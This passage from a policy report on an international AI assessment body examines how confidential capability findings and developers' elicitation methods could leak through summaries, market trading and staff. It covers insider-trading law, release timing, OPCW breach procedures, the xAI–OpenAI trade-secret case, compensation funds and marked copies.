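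An exact score gives a rival a target. Suppose Firm B tests Firm A's released model with ordinary prompts and gets 54%. If Firm B knows that Firm A's method reaches 64%, it knows that better prompts are worth searching for, and it can tell when it has probably found a method as good. Results for each task would help much more. If most of the additional successes were on tasks that require long experiments, Firm B would look for a method that helps a model plan.

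Test dates can help rivals narrow down how Firm A improved its results. If a first test failed on Monday and a second passed on Wednesday, Firm A did not have time to retrain a large model, so the improvement probably came from prompts or tools. If the successful test took place a week after Firm A bought a small software company, rivals would study that company's products.

The computing budget may be the most revealing of these details. A method that uses about as much computing power as the default setup probably relies on better instructions, while one that uses many times more probably lets the model think for longer or try each task repeatedly.

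### How harmless summaries add up

In a variation on the case, suppose Firm A's secret is that it runs the model 16 times on each task and has it choose its own best answer. Four documents appear over several months, and each looks safe to the person who approves it.

| Document | Statement | What a rival can work out |
|---|---|---|
| The public finding | The test used 1,000 tasks and 40,000 chip-hours | 40 chip-hours per task |
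| Firm A's product guide | One attempt at a task of this kind takes about 2.5 chip-hours | 16 attempts per task |
| State X's non-confidential summary | The prompt was the same for every attempt | The gain came from repetition |
| The review panel's ruling | The model selected its final answer without seeing the solutions | The model judged its own attempts |

Firm B now has most of the method without having seen a secret document. It would still have to work out how to make the model evaluate its own answers accurately, but it could start the next day.

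Averages can reveal confidential scores in the same way. If the body reports that five developers' models scored 58% on average, and four of the developers have published scores of 52%, 55%, 57% and 60%, readers can calculate that the fifth scored 66%.

In the Airbus report, for example, the panel deleted the date on which Airbus repaid a British loan. But it also said that the final payment included interest since 26 March 2018, and that the repayment was among the measures the EU announced to the WTO on 17 May 2018, so a reader can place the date within about seven weeks. On another page, the panel deleted the description of the change to the German loan several times and then called the change "the 2018 amendment". These slips probably did Airbus no harm, but both governments had checked the report.

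Checking each document separately will not catch this problem. The body should have one official check every new summary against a register of everything already public about the model, including court papers and the developer's own announcements. It should use the same template for every company, so that an unusual omission does not draw attention to what is missing. When it has to publish a quantity, it can use wide bands. Firm B worked out the number of attempts from the figure of 40,000 chip-hours, and would have learned almost nothing from "within the permitted budget".

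## Capability findings as market-moving information

Investors could profit from an unpublished finding without learning anything about Firm A's method. If a halt would lower Firm A's share price, anyone who hears of it a day early can sell before the price falls. The body therefore has to keep its conclusion secret until publication, in addition to protecting the company data behind it.

### How AI news has moved share prices

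On 27 January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia closed down 16.86%. According to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025), no company had ever lost so much market value in a day. Investors feared that R1, a new model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, meant that AI companies were spending too much on infrastructure. But DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, and Nvidia's shares regained almost 9% on 28 January. Investors evidently needed time to decide what the model meant, and some soon changed their minds.

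On 23 February 2026, IBM's shares fell 13.2%, their steepest daily drop in more than 25 years. Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) links the fall to Anthropic's announcement that its Claude Code tool could modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks and governments use on IBM machines. Fortune (2026) called the reaction panic because IBM already offered AI tools for the same job.

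Capability news can also raise share prices. Shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu closed up 29% in Hong Kong on 12 February 2026 after the company released its GLM-5 model, Lv reports in *Zhipu AI Pops After Chinese Startup Launches New Foundation Model*.

The closest precedent for a leaked capability finding came on 27 March 2026, when the press reported on a draft about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet released. By mid-afternoon in London, shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had fallen by more than 5% and Tenable's by 8.3%, according to London South East. The bank Berenberg, cited by Hargreaves Lansdown, thought the functions under discussion were not new in principle. Anthropic had no listed shares at the time, so the leak moved other companies' share prices.

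### Separating capability news from other causes

Economists estimate the effect of news by subtracting the return they would have expected anyway:

**Abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the movement of the whole market**

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares R1 with Kimi K3, a later Chinese model. The Nasdaq 100 fell about 3% after each release, but Nvidia fell 17.0% after R1 and only 4.6% after K3. If Nvidia's shares normally move one and a half times as much as the index, the market's fall would explain about 4.5 points of each drop, leaving more than 12 points for R1 and almost nothing for K3. This calculation may attribute too much of Nvidia's fall to the market, because news of each release probably helped push the index down. The paper also notes that other news from the same days could have affected prices.

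Zhipu's stock lost 35.1% after K3. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which also develop models but have other large businesses, had no significant losses. A halt might likewise hurt a company that only builds models much more than a large technology group.

The effects are usually smaller than in these famous cases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases by leading developers. From the day before a release to the day after it, the shares most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed by an average of about 1.1 percentage points. For the 36 releases by other developers, the difference was about 0.3 points. Releases often come close together, so *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) estimates the effects of overlapping events jointly.

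Heavy trading is not good evidence that AI news caused a price change. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) found that trading in service companies roughly doubled around an AI event on 24 February 2026, but trading in the comparison group also roughly doubled.

Some price changes have too many causes to separate. *China AI stocks surge as new models launch* (Invezz, 2026) notes that China's premier urged wider use of AI in the same week that Zhipu's shares rose. Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November 2026, and by then had lost 47.5% since 6 October. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) cites tighter credit, doubts about AI spending, an accounting investigation and a scandal that led to the chief executive's exit. If the body had published a finding that day, nobody could have measured its effect on the share price with any confidence.

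Ordinary business news can move a company's shares more than a capability finding or a model release. IBM's shares fell 25% in July 2026 after it missed revenue forecasts, according to Fortune (2026). Still, a finding that stops a company from training is likely to affect its shares more than a typical model release, because it changes what the company may legally do.

### Which developers investors can trade

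| Developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | On the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company |
| Meta | Listed |
| OpenAI | Preparing to list, probably in 2027 |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | On the Hong Kong exchange since January 2026 |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi | Listed in Hong Kong |

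Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Zhipu's offering raised HK$4.17 billion, a little over half a billion US dollars, according to Caixin Global's account of GLM-5 (2026).

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and announced the filing because it expected the news to leak (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By November the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

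Investors can also trade on news about an unlisted developer. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) describes how reports of the possible delay in June hurt the shares of banks and of SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors. A trading ban that covered only Firm A's shares would therefore be too narrow.

### When an unpublished finding is inside information

An unpublished finding is material non-public information if it would matter to a reasonable investor. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely the event is and how much it would matter.

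Suppose a halt would lower Firm A's share price by 20%. An official learns that assessors now consider a halt 70% likely, while the public estimate is 20%. The expected fall is 14% for the official and 4% for everyone else. A draft finding can therefore be material long before anyone signs it. A finding in Firm A's favour can be material too, because it removes a risk that was holding down the price.

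| Who | What they may know early |
|---|---|
| Assessors | The test result and the draft finding |
| Officials in State X | The finding, and whether the state will challenge it |
| Delegates from other states | The draft, or how their government will vote |
| Firm A's staff | The internal score of 66%, perhaps before any inspection |
| Suppliers and data centre operators | Cancelled chip orders or an unexplained drop in computing |

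Suppliers are easy to overlook because they may never see a confidential document, but someone who runs Firm A's data centre could infer a halt from its electricity use.

### Insider trading law in the United States

The main US rule on insider trading, SEC Rule 10b-5, prohibits deception in connection with securities trading, not all trading on secret information. Prosecutors normally have to show that the trader, or the person who supplied the tip, breached a duty of trust. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a lawyer who bought shares in a company that his firm's client planned to take over. He owed no duty to that company, but he had deceived his own firm and its client.

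An assessor who promised the body secrecy and then sold Firm A's shares would be in much the same position. The assessor could also be liable for trading another company's securities. In 2024 a jury found a drug company executive, Matthew Panuwat, liable for buying options in a similar company after he learned that a buyer was about to acquire his own company. An assessor who sold Nvidia shares because of a secret finding about Firm A could face a similar case.

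Tips are harder to punish because, under *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the person who reveals the information must have done so for a personal benefit, which can include making a gift to a friend. An official who leaked the finding only to warn the public might not meet that test, and an investor who traded on the warning might also escape liability.

The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that members of Congress, their staff and other federal officials owe a duty of trust over non-public information they receive through their jobs. That duty would cover an official in Washington who read the draft finding. The Act does not create such a duty for foreign delegates or for the body's own staff.

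Prosecutors have also tried to treat government secrets as property. David Blaszczak, a consultant, learned from an official at the US agency that runs Medicare that it planned to cut medical payments. He passed the plans to a hedge fund, which bet against the companies affected. In 2018 a jury acquitted the defendants of ordinary insider trading but convicted them under other fraud and theft laws, most of which required the plans to be property or a thing of value. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 2019. After the Supreme Court told it to reconsider, the appeals court held in December 2022, by two votes to one, that an agency's plans for a regulation are not its property.

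The dissenting judge thought an agency's secrets could be as valuable as a company's. On the majority's reasoning, the body's decision to halt Firm A is probably not property, because it is regulatory. But the score and prompts that Firm A supplied are business secrets, which the Supreme Court has treated as property since *Carpenter v. United States* (1987). Oddly, an assessor who traded on the score could therefore face fraud charges that might fail against a clerk who traded on the halt date alone.

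### The EU Market Abuse Regulation

EU law prohibits insider trading even without proof that the trader betrayed someone. Inside information is non-public information that is precise, concerns a company or its securities and would probably have a significant effect on prices. People who get it through their work may not trade on it, and neither may anyone else who knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information. Disclosing it outside the normal course of a job is illegal, even if the person disclosing it gains nothing. The official who leaked to warn the public would therefore have a weaker defence under EU law than under US law, though protections for journalism and whistleblowing might apply.

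The regulation covers conduct anywhere in the world, but only for instruments linked to EU trading venues. Many US shares also trade in Germany, so a delegate who sold Firm A's shares on Nasdaq could still break EU law.

### Immunity, foreign delegates and prediction markets

International officials usually have immunity only for official acts, and selling shares for private profit is not one. The head of the organisation can also waive immunity. Getting evidence is a more practical problem, because national courts normally cannot compel an international organisation to hand over its files. Investigators could see that a translator had sold shares on Thursday, but they would need the organisation's cooperation to learn that he had opened the draft the day before.

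Delegates with diplomatic status have broader immunity from prosecution in the host country unless their own government waives it, which it may not want to do if it ordered the trades. Suppose State Y's investment fund sells Firm A's shares after State Y's delegate reads the draft. Liability under *O'Hagan* depends on deceiving the source of the information, and the delegate has not deceived State Y. The case would be stronger if State Y had promised the body not to trade, so the agreement should include that promise.

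On prediction markets, people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as "Firm A reaches the trigger by June". US derivatives law bans trading on misappropriated information, and a 2010 provision bars federal employees from trading on government secrets. Both rules apply if the contract counts as a swap, a kind of derivative. Several states have disputed that sports contracts are swaps.

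The EU regulation probably does not cover a contract that depends only on a test result, because such a contract may not be a financial instrument under EU law. Offshore markets that do not check their users' identities are even harder to police. The body's terms of employment should ban staff from trading these contracts, whatever securities law requires.

### Firm A's duty to its investors

Suppose the body sends Firm A a confidential draft on Monday, and Firm A must report its quarterly results on Tuesday. US law does not require a company to disclose every important fact immediately, but it prohibits statements that are misleading because they omit such a fact. Firm A could decline to discuss the draft, but it could not tell investors that its next model was on schedule if the draft gave it reason to expect a delay.

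Nasdaq's rules go further and normally require prompt disclosure of material news, but allow some delay if the company can keep the news confidential. EU rules similarly allow a delay to protect a company's legitimate interests, but the company must publish once an accurate rumour shows that the information has leaked. In Hong Kong, a listed company need not disclose what a local law prohibits it from disclosing. Zhipu could rely on this exemption only if Hong Kong wrote the body's secrecy rules into its own law, and would otherwise need a waiver from the regulator.

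Firm A must also stop its insiders from trading. Anthropic let staff sell 10% of their shares on its first day on Nasdaq (Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). If Firm A allowed such a sale while its managers knew about the draft, buyers would have good reason to sue. A company about to list has a harder choice because buyers rely on its prospectus. It would probably have to postpone the offering or disclose the draft.

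The problem may begin before the body is involved. Once Firm A knows that its model scored 66%, it should not warn investors that a future model "may" reach the trigger, because US courts have found it misleading for companies to describe a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred.

The agreement should require silence for hours rather than weeks. If securities law obliges a company to speak earlier, the agreement should let it publish one agreed sentence, such as "The body is reviewing one of our models, and the outcome could limit its training." That sentence would itself move the share price, but all investors would receive it at the same time.

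### How both aircraft makers won in 2010

The first WTO ruling on subsidies for Airbus shows how quickly a confidential result can become public once the parties know it. On 22 March 2010, Boeing (2010) announced that it expected the panel's final decision the next day. The panel then gave its confidential report to the United States and the EU. HeraldNet's *WTO rules against Airbus over subsidies* (2010) quotes three officials with knowledge of the report, who described it that same day. AviationPros' *WTO rules Airbus got illegal subsidies that helped it overtake Boeing* (2010) reports that US lawmakers who had been briefed also discussed it, although it was due to stay confidential for months.

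Boeing (2010) called the ruling a "powerful, landmark judgment". Airbus said the panel had rejected 70% of the US claims and found no "material injury" to any US interest (statement reproduced in Reliable Plant's *Airbus responds to WTO panel report*).

The WTO published the report on 30 June, 99 days later. *What the WTO Held* (2010), an unsigned paper critical of Airbus, quotes the report's findings that every launch aid contract the United States had challenged was a subsidy and that European subsidies had caused "serious prejudice" to US interests. Material injury is a separate legal test, so Airbus could deny it and still have lost on the main issue. Counting rejected claims was also misleading, because a few successful claims can matter more than many failed ones.

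Airbus had also said that the ruling did not affect possible funding for its next aircraft, the A350. But the same paper quotes its parent company, EADS, warning shareholders that it could give "no assurances" that government financing would continue, partly because of the case.

The argument continued after publication. USTR celebrated the result in *United States Achieves Landmark Victory in WTO Airbus Case* (2010), while Airbus (2010) repeated its figure of 70%. But from 30 June, investors could check both accounts against the report.

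Firm A could do the same with a confidential finding. It could truthfully announce that its model scored 54% on a standard test, while State Y truthfully announced that the model had scored above 60%. Investors would not know that both scores came from the same model with different elicitation. The body should therefore publish its finding before either side comments, with the result and its scope in the first lines.

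### Controls for economic statistics and drug approvals

| Control | US economic statistics | US drug approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Trading bans | Officials may not trade on unpublished figures | Most staff may not own shares in drug companies |
| Access | For major crop reports, analysts work behind locked doors without phones or internet | Staff see applications through internal databases |
| Timing | Fixed calendar; the jobs report appears an hour before the stock market opens | Target dates are known, but a decision can come early |
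| Notice | Publication to everyone at once, with advance access for the president's advisers | The company hears first and usually makes the announcement |

Strict physical controls have a long history. In 1905 an official at the US Department of Agriculture leaked cotton estimates by moving a window blind to signal an accomplice outside. The department now seals the blinds while analysts prepare its most sensitive reports.

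Trading bans can be evaded. Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration, learned about drug decisions from an internal database and traded on them through other people's accounts. He made more than $3.7 million before his arrest in 2011. A ban on owning shares did not stop him, but records of who had opened which files helped investigators connect him to the trades.

Giving politicians early access is a weakness even if they never reveal a number. On 1 June 2018, about an hour before the US jobs report was released, President Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to seeing it. Traders took this as a sign of good figures, and bond yields rose. The UK's Office for National Statistics had stopped giving ministers and officials early access to its figures in 2017, partly to protect public trust.

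The crop report is a better model for a capability finding than drug approval, because it does not rely on the company to announce the result. Firm A should still get a short warning, since it has to stop the training run.

### A release timetable for Firm A

The following timetable assumes that Firm A's shares trade on Nasdaq. Friday night in New York is Saturday morning in Hong Kong, so both exchanges are closed.

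| Time in New York | Step | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Months ahead | The body fixes dates for all findings, lists everyone with access and bans them from trading AI-related shares and event contracts | Someone trades through a relative |
| Wednesday | Firm A and State X check two drafts for trade secrets, one for each possible result | The assessors' questions reveal which draft is real |
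| Friday, 8.15 p.m. | After-hours trading has ended, and the assessors sign the finding | An assessor who has known the score for days has already tipped off a trader |
| Friday, 8.30 p.m. | Firm A and State X receive the finding, and Firm A pauses training | Data centre staff notice and tell others |
| Friday, 9 p.m. | The body sends the finding to all states, news agencies and the public at the same moment | The website crashes, or a forged finding appears first |
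| Sunday, 6 p.m. | Trading in US share index futures resumes | Prediction markets have been open all weekend |
| Monday, before 9.30 a.m. | Nasdaq decides whether to delay trading in Firm A's shares | Prices in Hong Kong have already moved |

Preparing two drafts lets translators and web staff work without knowing the result. Negative findings should come out in the same Friday slot as halts, because otherwise investors would know the result as soon as they saw the time of the announcement.

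The half hour before publication gives State X an advantage over State Y, which State Y may resent. The advantage is small because the main exchanges are closed, and State X needs the time to make sure that Firm A stops. A digital signature on the finding would let news agencies reject a forgery.

If an accurate rumour appears before Friday, or the price of Firm A's shares changes sharply for no apparent reason, the body should publish as soon as the finding is ready. Until then, it should confirm only that a review is under way. It could also ask the US Securities and Exchange Commission to suspend trading in the shares, which the Commission may do for up to ten business days.

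Assessors should depart from the calendar if the model is an immediate danger. If they conclude that training must stop, they should order the pause that day, even if it causes some disorder in the market, because investors can recover from a bad day's trading more easily than the public can recover from the harm a dangerous model could do.

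## Leaks and the remedies for them

Once someone has read Firm A's elicitation method, the disclosure can't be undone, whereas a court can recover the profit from an illegal share sale. The OPCW's detailed procedure for dealing with leaks concentrates on the person responsible and offers very little to the company whose information was leaked.

### The OPCW's breach procedure

Suppose an inspector tells a friend at a rival manufacturer about the catalyst at the British flame retardant plant. Under the OPCW policy, this is a breach whatever the inspector's motive, even if it does no harm. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure is a violation too. The case would then go through these steps:

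1. The Director-General must investigate if the known facts support a reasonable belief that someone broke the rules, or if a member state alleges a breach. The company has no right to demand an investigation, so it has to persuade the British government to complain.
2. The Director-General, or a senior official he or she appoints, reviews the evidence and may close a weak case. Otherwise the investigators interview staff in confidence, consult industry representatives whom the states nominate, and may ask states how they handled the information. They may not coerce anyone.
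3. In the meantime, the Director-General can take the suspect off certain work, block access to files, stop the suspect's pay or, in a serious case, suspend the suspect.
4. The Director-General writes a report in two versions. The full version is confidential and goes to those directly involved, including the accused inspector and the state that complained. Any member state can ask for the edited version, which leaves out the secrets. If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should send a progress report.
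5. Current staff face discipline under the staff rules. Former staff may receive a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again or the loss of benefits such as their provident fund, a staff savings scheme.
6. After a serious breach that has caused damage, the Director-General may waive the inspector's immunity so that a national court can hear the case. The inspector may be able to appeal against the waiver.
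7. If the British government is not satisfied with the report, it can ask for the Confidentiality Commission, a group of 20 experts with four from each of five world regions. The commission tries mediation first and then makes recommendations. Its decisions bind only when two states in dispute have agreed to that in advance.

The Director-General's report must also assess how serious the breach was, taking into account whether it was deliberate, how much damage it caused and whether anyone gained from it.

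One weakness is that the head of the organisation investigates its own staff. The Confidentiality Commission is more independent, but it settles disputes between states and the OPCW, and companies cannot bring a case to it. Another weakness is that immunity can be waived only after damage has happened, and Firm A might never be able to show that a competitor had used its method.

Once the Director-General has waived immunity, any punishment depends on national law. Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, compared the laws members had passed. South Africa allowed up to ten years in prison for disclosing protected information, and the United Kingdom up to two. If the inspector lives in a country outside the convention, the Director-General can only seek permission to encourage that country to act.

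### Who pays the company

Under the treaty's Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW "shall not be held liable for any breach of confidentiality" by its staff. The policy leaves compensation to the member states. Compensation was on the policy drafters' agenda, but nobody had made any further proposal, according to a report of the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW.

The rule protects the OPCW's finances. Member states fund the organisation, whose yearly budget is below €100 million, so one large claim could stop inspections everywhere. But the rule leaves the flame retardant company with poor alternatives. The company could sue the inspector, who probably could not pay, or the competitor, if it could prove that the competitor had knowingly taken the secret. Otherwise, the company would need a national law that makes its own government pay.

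### Claims against the United States

In the United States, section 6713 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code lets a company sue the government if an OPCW inspector takes its property, which can include trade secrets. The company can also claim damages for other civil wrongs by inspectors. The government may not invoke sovereign immunity, which normally protects a state from being sued without its consent.

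A company bringing a claim over taken property must give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress by diplomacy and other means. The company must then present enough evidence that an inspector disclosed or took its information without authorisation. If it does, the government has to disprove the claim. The court considers how valuable and how available the information was, and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

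Placing the burden of proof on State X helps a company whose evidence is circumstantial, but it could favor Firm A too much. If a rival announced a comparable method three months after an inspection, Firm A could point to the timing, and State X would have to prove that no inspector had leaked anything.

The law also lets the attorney general sue to recover the money from a foreign state that directed one of its nationals to leak information as an inspector and then refused to reimburse the United States. Once a court has held the United States liable, the inspector and any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak face at least ten years of sanctions, including frozen assets and a ban on US bank loans. Visa bans cover the inspector and the inspector's spouse and young children. Foreign governments that encouraged a leak face at least five years of sanctions, though the president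 can waive these for national security reasons.

Severe penalties may deter a company from bribing an inspector, but in an AI agreement they would let State X's courts and officials decide whether Firm B, the main competitor of State X's national champion, loses access to banks and technology. State Y would probably pass a matching law. An independent panel should establish that a leak occurred before any state imposes sanctions for it.

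### The record of leaks

The OPCW's best-known breach concerned its investigation of a 2018 chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. In March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon there. Syria and its ally Russia denied using chemical weapons and accused insurgents of staging the attack. In May a group of academics published an internal engineering assessment, by a person the OPCW calls Inspector A, that cast doubt on how two gas cylinders had reached the site.

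The Director-General opened an inquiry in July, as the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) recounts. The Deputy Director-General led it with two outside investigators, according to Melono's *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing* (2020). They interviewed 29 witnesses and concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors, neither of whom took part in the inquiry, had committed deliberate and serious breaches.

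The Daily Herald reported that the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, said the two were "not whistle-blowers" but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. A former inspector also denied being a whistleblower, according to a meeting summary circulated by the United Nations (2020). He said that by July 2018 the team seriously doubted that a chemical attack had occurred, and that he wanted science and engineering to settle the matter. Syria sent the OPCW written questions about the inquiry and asked it to publish them (Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW, *Note Verbal*, 2020).

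The breach is well established, regardless of who was right about the cylinders. The inquiry took about seven months, and a leaked elicitation method might lose most of its value in that time. The case also involved a motive that financial penalties do little to deter. An assessor who thought the finding on Firm A was wrong might likewise publish the logs to prove it. The AI body could reduce that risk by attaching dissenting opinions to its confidential report and requiring the review panel to read them.

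In the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran, a government under investigation, alleged that confidential information had leaked for two decades. It had complained in 2005 that Western media published the Director General's restricted reports before the Board met. Iran also objected that these reports and the agency's technical briefings contained more detail than necessary.

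The claim about the press is easy to believe, since journalists regularly quote the IAEA's restricted reports on Iran. But this does not show that IAEA staff leaked them, because the governments on the Board receive the reports too. Iran's remedy of putting less in the reports would also make it harder for the Board to judge Iran's compliance.

In May 2025 the IAEA made its own accusation, reporting conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, said the next month that this dated back several years. It is not publicly clear whether Iran got the documents from an insider or by spying. If the agency is right, its files were insecure in a way that Iran's complaint did not mention, and the state under inspection benefited.

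None of these cases is known to have involved a company's trade secrets, but that is only mildly reassuring. A company that lost a secret would have good reason to keep quiet, a competitor that received it would not announce it, and the OPCW gives its full breach reports only to those involved.

### Why xAI's suit against OpenAI failed

xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to hold a competitor responsible even when the victim can name a suspect. Eight xAI employees left for OpenAI at around the same time in 2025. xAI accused two engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code and other confidential material, and claimed that OpenAI had encouraged the theft.

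Judge Rita Lin, who also decided Anthropic's case in California, dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her view that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin refused xAI's request for a six-month pause to gather evidence because xAI should have investigated before suing.

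xAI's new complaint relied on a presentation that Li gave when he applied to OpenAI. It alleged that OpenAI had asked him to discuss a past project, that its engineers worked in the same field, and that his slides contained details of how xAI trained its Grok 4 model. The first slide was marked "confidential material".

Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, dismissed the case for good on 15 June. In her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she held that asking a candidate about previous work is a routine part of hiring and does not amount to asking for secrets. xAI had not alleged that Li showed the slides, and it was unclear how much detail he gave. Even if the interviewers had seen the label, they could have thought it referred to Li's own confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. They also might not have known that the material was a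 trade secret rather than merely sensitive.

In another case, Li had refused to say whether he shared xAI's secrets, invoking his right against self-incrimination. Lin held that even if his refusal suggested he had shared them, it did not show what OpenAI knew. She added that under the federal trade secrets law, a company misappropriates a secret only if it actively acquires it, discloses it or uses it, so merely receiving one is not enough.

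The decision is sound on the facts xAI alleged, because employers could otherwise be sued over ordinary interviews. It leaves open whether OpenAI received or used any trade secrets. xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* reports that OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay OpenAI's legal costs. The risk of such an order could discourage a smaller developer from suing.

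If a leak came from an inspector, section 6713 might help a US company more than ordinary trade secrets law. The section lets companies sue foreign businesses for the unauthorised "receipt" of property as well as its use. The company would still have to show that the receipt resulted from a civil wrong connected with an inspection.

### Evidence that a rival used a secret

If its suit had continued, xAI would have needed to show that stolen material had influenced OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that this is difficult because outsiders cannot inspect a competitor's training, and even developers do not fully understand how particular inputs affect a model's abilities.

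Courts have accepted indirect evidence in cases about other technologies. One case was between the self-driving car company WeRide and a competitor founded by its former chief executive. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently so quickly. In another case, a product contained the same peculiar bugs as the software its maker had allegedly copied.

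A competitor's rapid improvement is weaker evidence of a leak when the method is like Firm A's, because a competitor can find a better prompt in an afternoon. Suppose Firm A thinks there is a 10% chance that a leak reached Firm B, and Firm B's score then jumps. If such a jump would happen 90% of the time with the stolen method and 30% of the time without it, the probability of a leak rises only to 25%, which is enough to justify Firm A's concern but not to win in court.

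The AI body could have better evidence than an ordinary plaintiff, because its inspectors may lawfully see both companies' methods. Independent experts could compare the two and report only whether they found signs of copying. The agreement would have to expressly permit this use of the data. The body's management should not choose the experts, since a match might prove that its staff had leaked the method.

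### A compensation fund

A fund could pay Firm A for a proven leak without requiring proof that anyone had used the secret. The loss depends mainly on how long Firm A would otherwise have kept its lead. If the method earns an extra $50 million a month, the leak costs about $300 million if competitors would have found the method in six months anyway, and $100 million if they would have found it in two.

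Firm A would want to exaggerate this figure, so the fund could require each developer to declare the value of its secret before the inspection and pay a premium in proportion. With ten developers, a declared value of $300 million each and a 2% yearly chance of a leak at each company, the expected cost is $60 million a year, or $6 million per developer. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how often such a body would leak.

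The main financial risk is a single breach that exposes every company's methods. If hackers copied all ten methods from the body's computers, the fund would owe $3 billion. Member states would have to guarantee payment above a certain amount, or the body could reduce the risk by leaving the methods with the companies.

A fund to compensate developers for leaks would make them more willing to cooperate, but it would not deter an assessor from leaking. The assessment body might be more careful if part of each payment came from its own budget. But its managers would then have a reason not to look for leaks, and developers would receive nothing for leaks that nobody detected, so outside auditors should do the looking.

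### Limits on later employment

A waiting period before assessors can join an AI developer would deter companies from hiring them for the confidential data they have seen. A similar period has been suggested for people who read confidential evidence in trade disputes.

The limit could be hard to enforce in California, where many AI companies have offices. California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. It also rejects the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which some courts assume that a person in a similar new job will use the old employer's secrets. The body could avoid relying on California's courts by holding back part of each assessor's pay until the waiting period ends, much as the OPCW can withhold benefits from former staff.

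Keeping a person out of a company can make a later lawsuit against that company harder. xAI obtained a court order that temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI, which then withdrew its job offer. Beck Reed Riden notes that because Li never started work, xAI had no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used his knowledge through his employment. Firm A should accept that disadvantage, since preventing the use of its method is worth more than a stronger claim for damages.

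An employment limit does not stop an assessor from selling the method while still working for the body. It also does not cover officials who return to State Y's government, unless the agreement bars them from advising state AI programmes.

### Marked copies and access logs

Marked copies help identify who leaked a document. Each reader receives a version with slightly different wording. If 20 phrases each have two possible wordings, there are more than a million combinations, enough to give each of 50 readers a different copy. Even if a leaker rewrites half the phrases, the other ten still allow 1,024 combinations.

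Small changes in wording can alter a model's score, so inspectors should test the original method and put the marks only in reading copies. Readers could find and remove the marks by comparing their copies. Marks also fail when a reader remembers the idea and explains it in new words, which is probably the easiest way to leak a short method.

A decoy could reveal some copying of this kind. Firm A might include an odd but harmless step that does not improve the score. Suppose the step would appear in half of copied methods but only 1% of independent ones. If the experts found it in Firm B's method, the 25% probability in the earlier example would rise to about 94%. But a careful engineer at Firm B would test each step and delete the decoy because it is useless.

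Visible labels make it harder for a recipient to claim ignorance, though they would not help if the leak happened in conversation. Lin contrasted Li's slides with a document from another case that bore the owner's name and the words "Internal Only". Every page of Firm A's method should therefore carry Firm A's name, a statement that the contents are a trade secret and a ban on any use outside the assessment.

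Access logs record who opened each file and when. Tanzman and Kellman suggested that national authorities keep records of everyone who receives a company's confidential information. An AI body could also log each page an assessor views, and send an alert if someone opens files unrelated to their work. This would deter browsing and mass copying. It would also help clear innocent staff, provided suspects could not edit the log.

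Logs cannot show what a person did with information they were allowed to read. If 12 assessors opened the method for good reasons, the log only narrows the search to 12 people. A marked copy might identify one of them if the text were found elsewhere, but after a spoken leak the body might never know who was responsible.

The body should warn Firm A and the other developers as soon as it confirms a leak, without waiting to identify the source. Firm A could then seek court orders against known recipients before they use the method. A leaked method could also raise other companies' models above 60%, so inspectors should quickly retest any model that had been close to the trigger.
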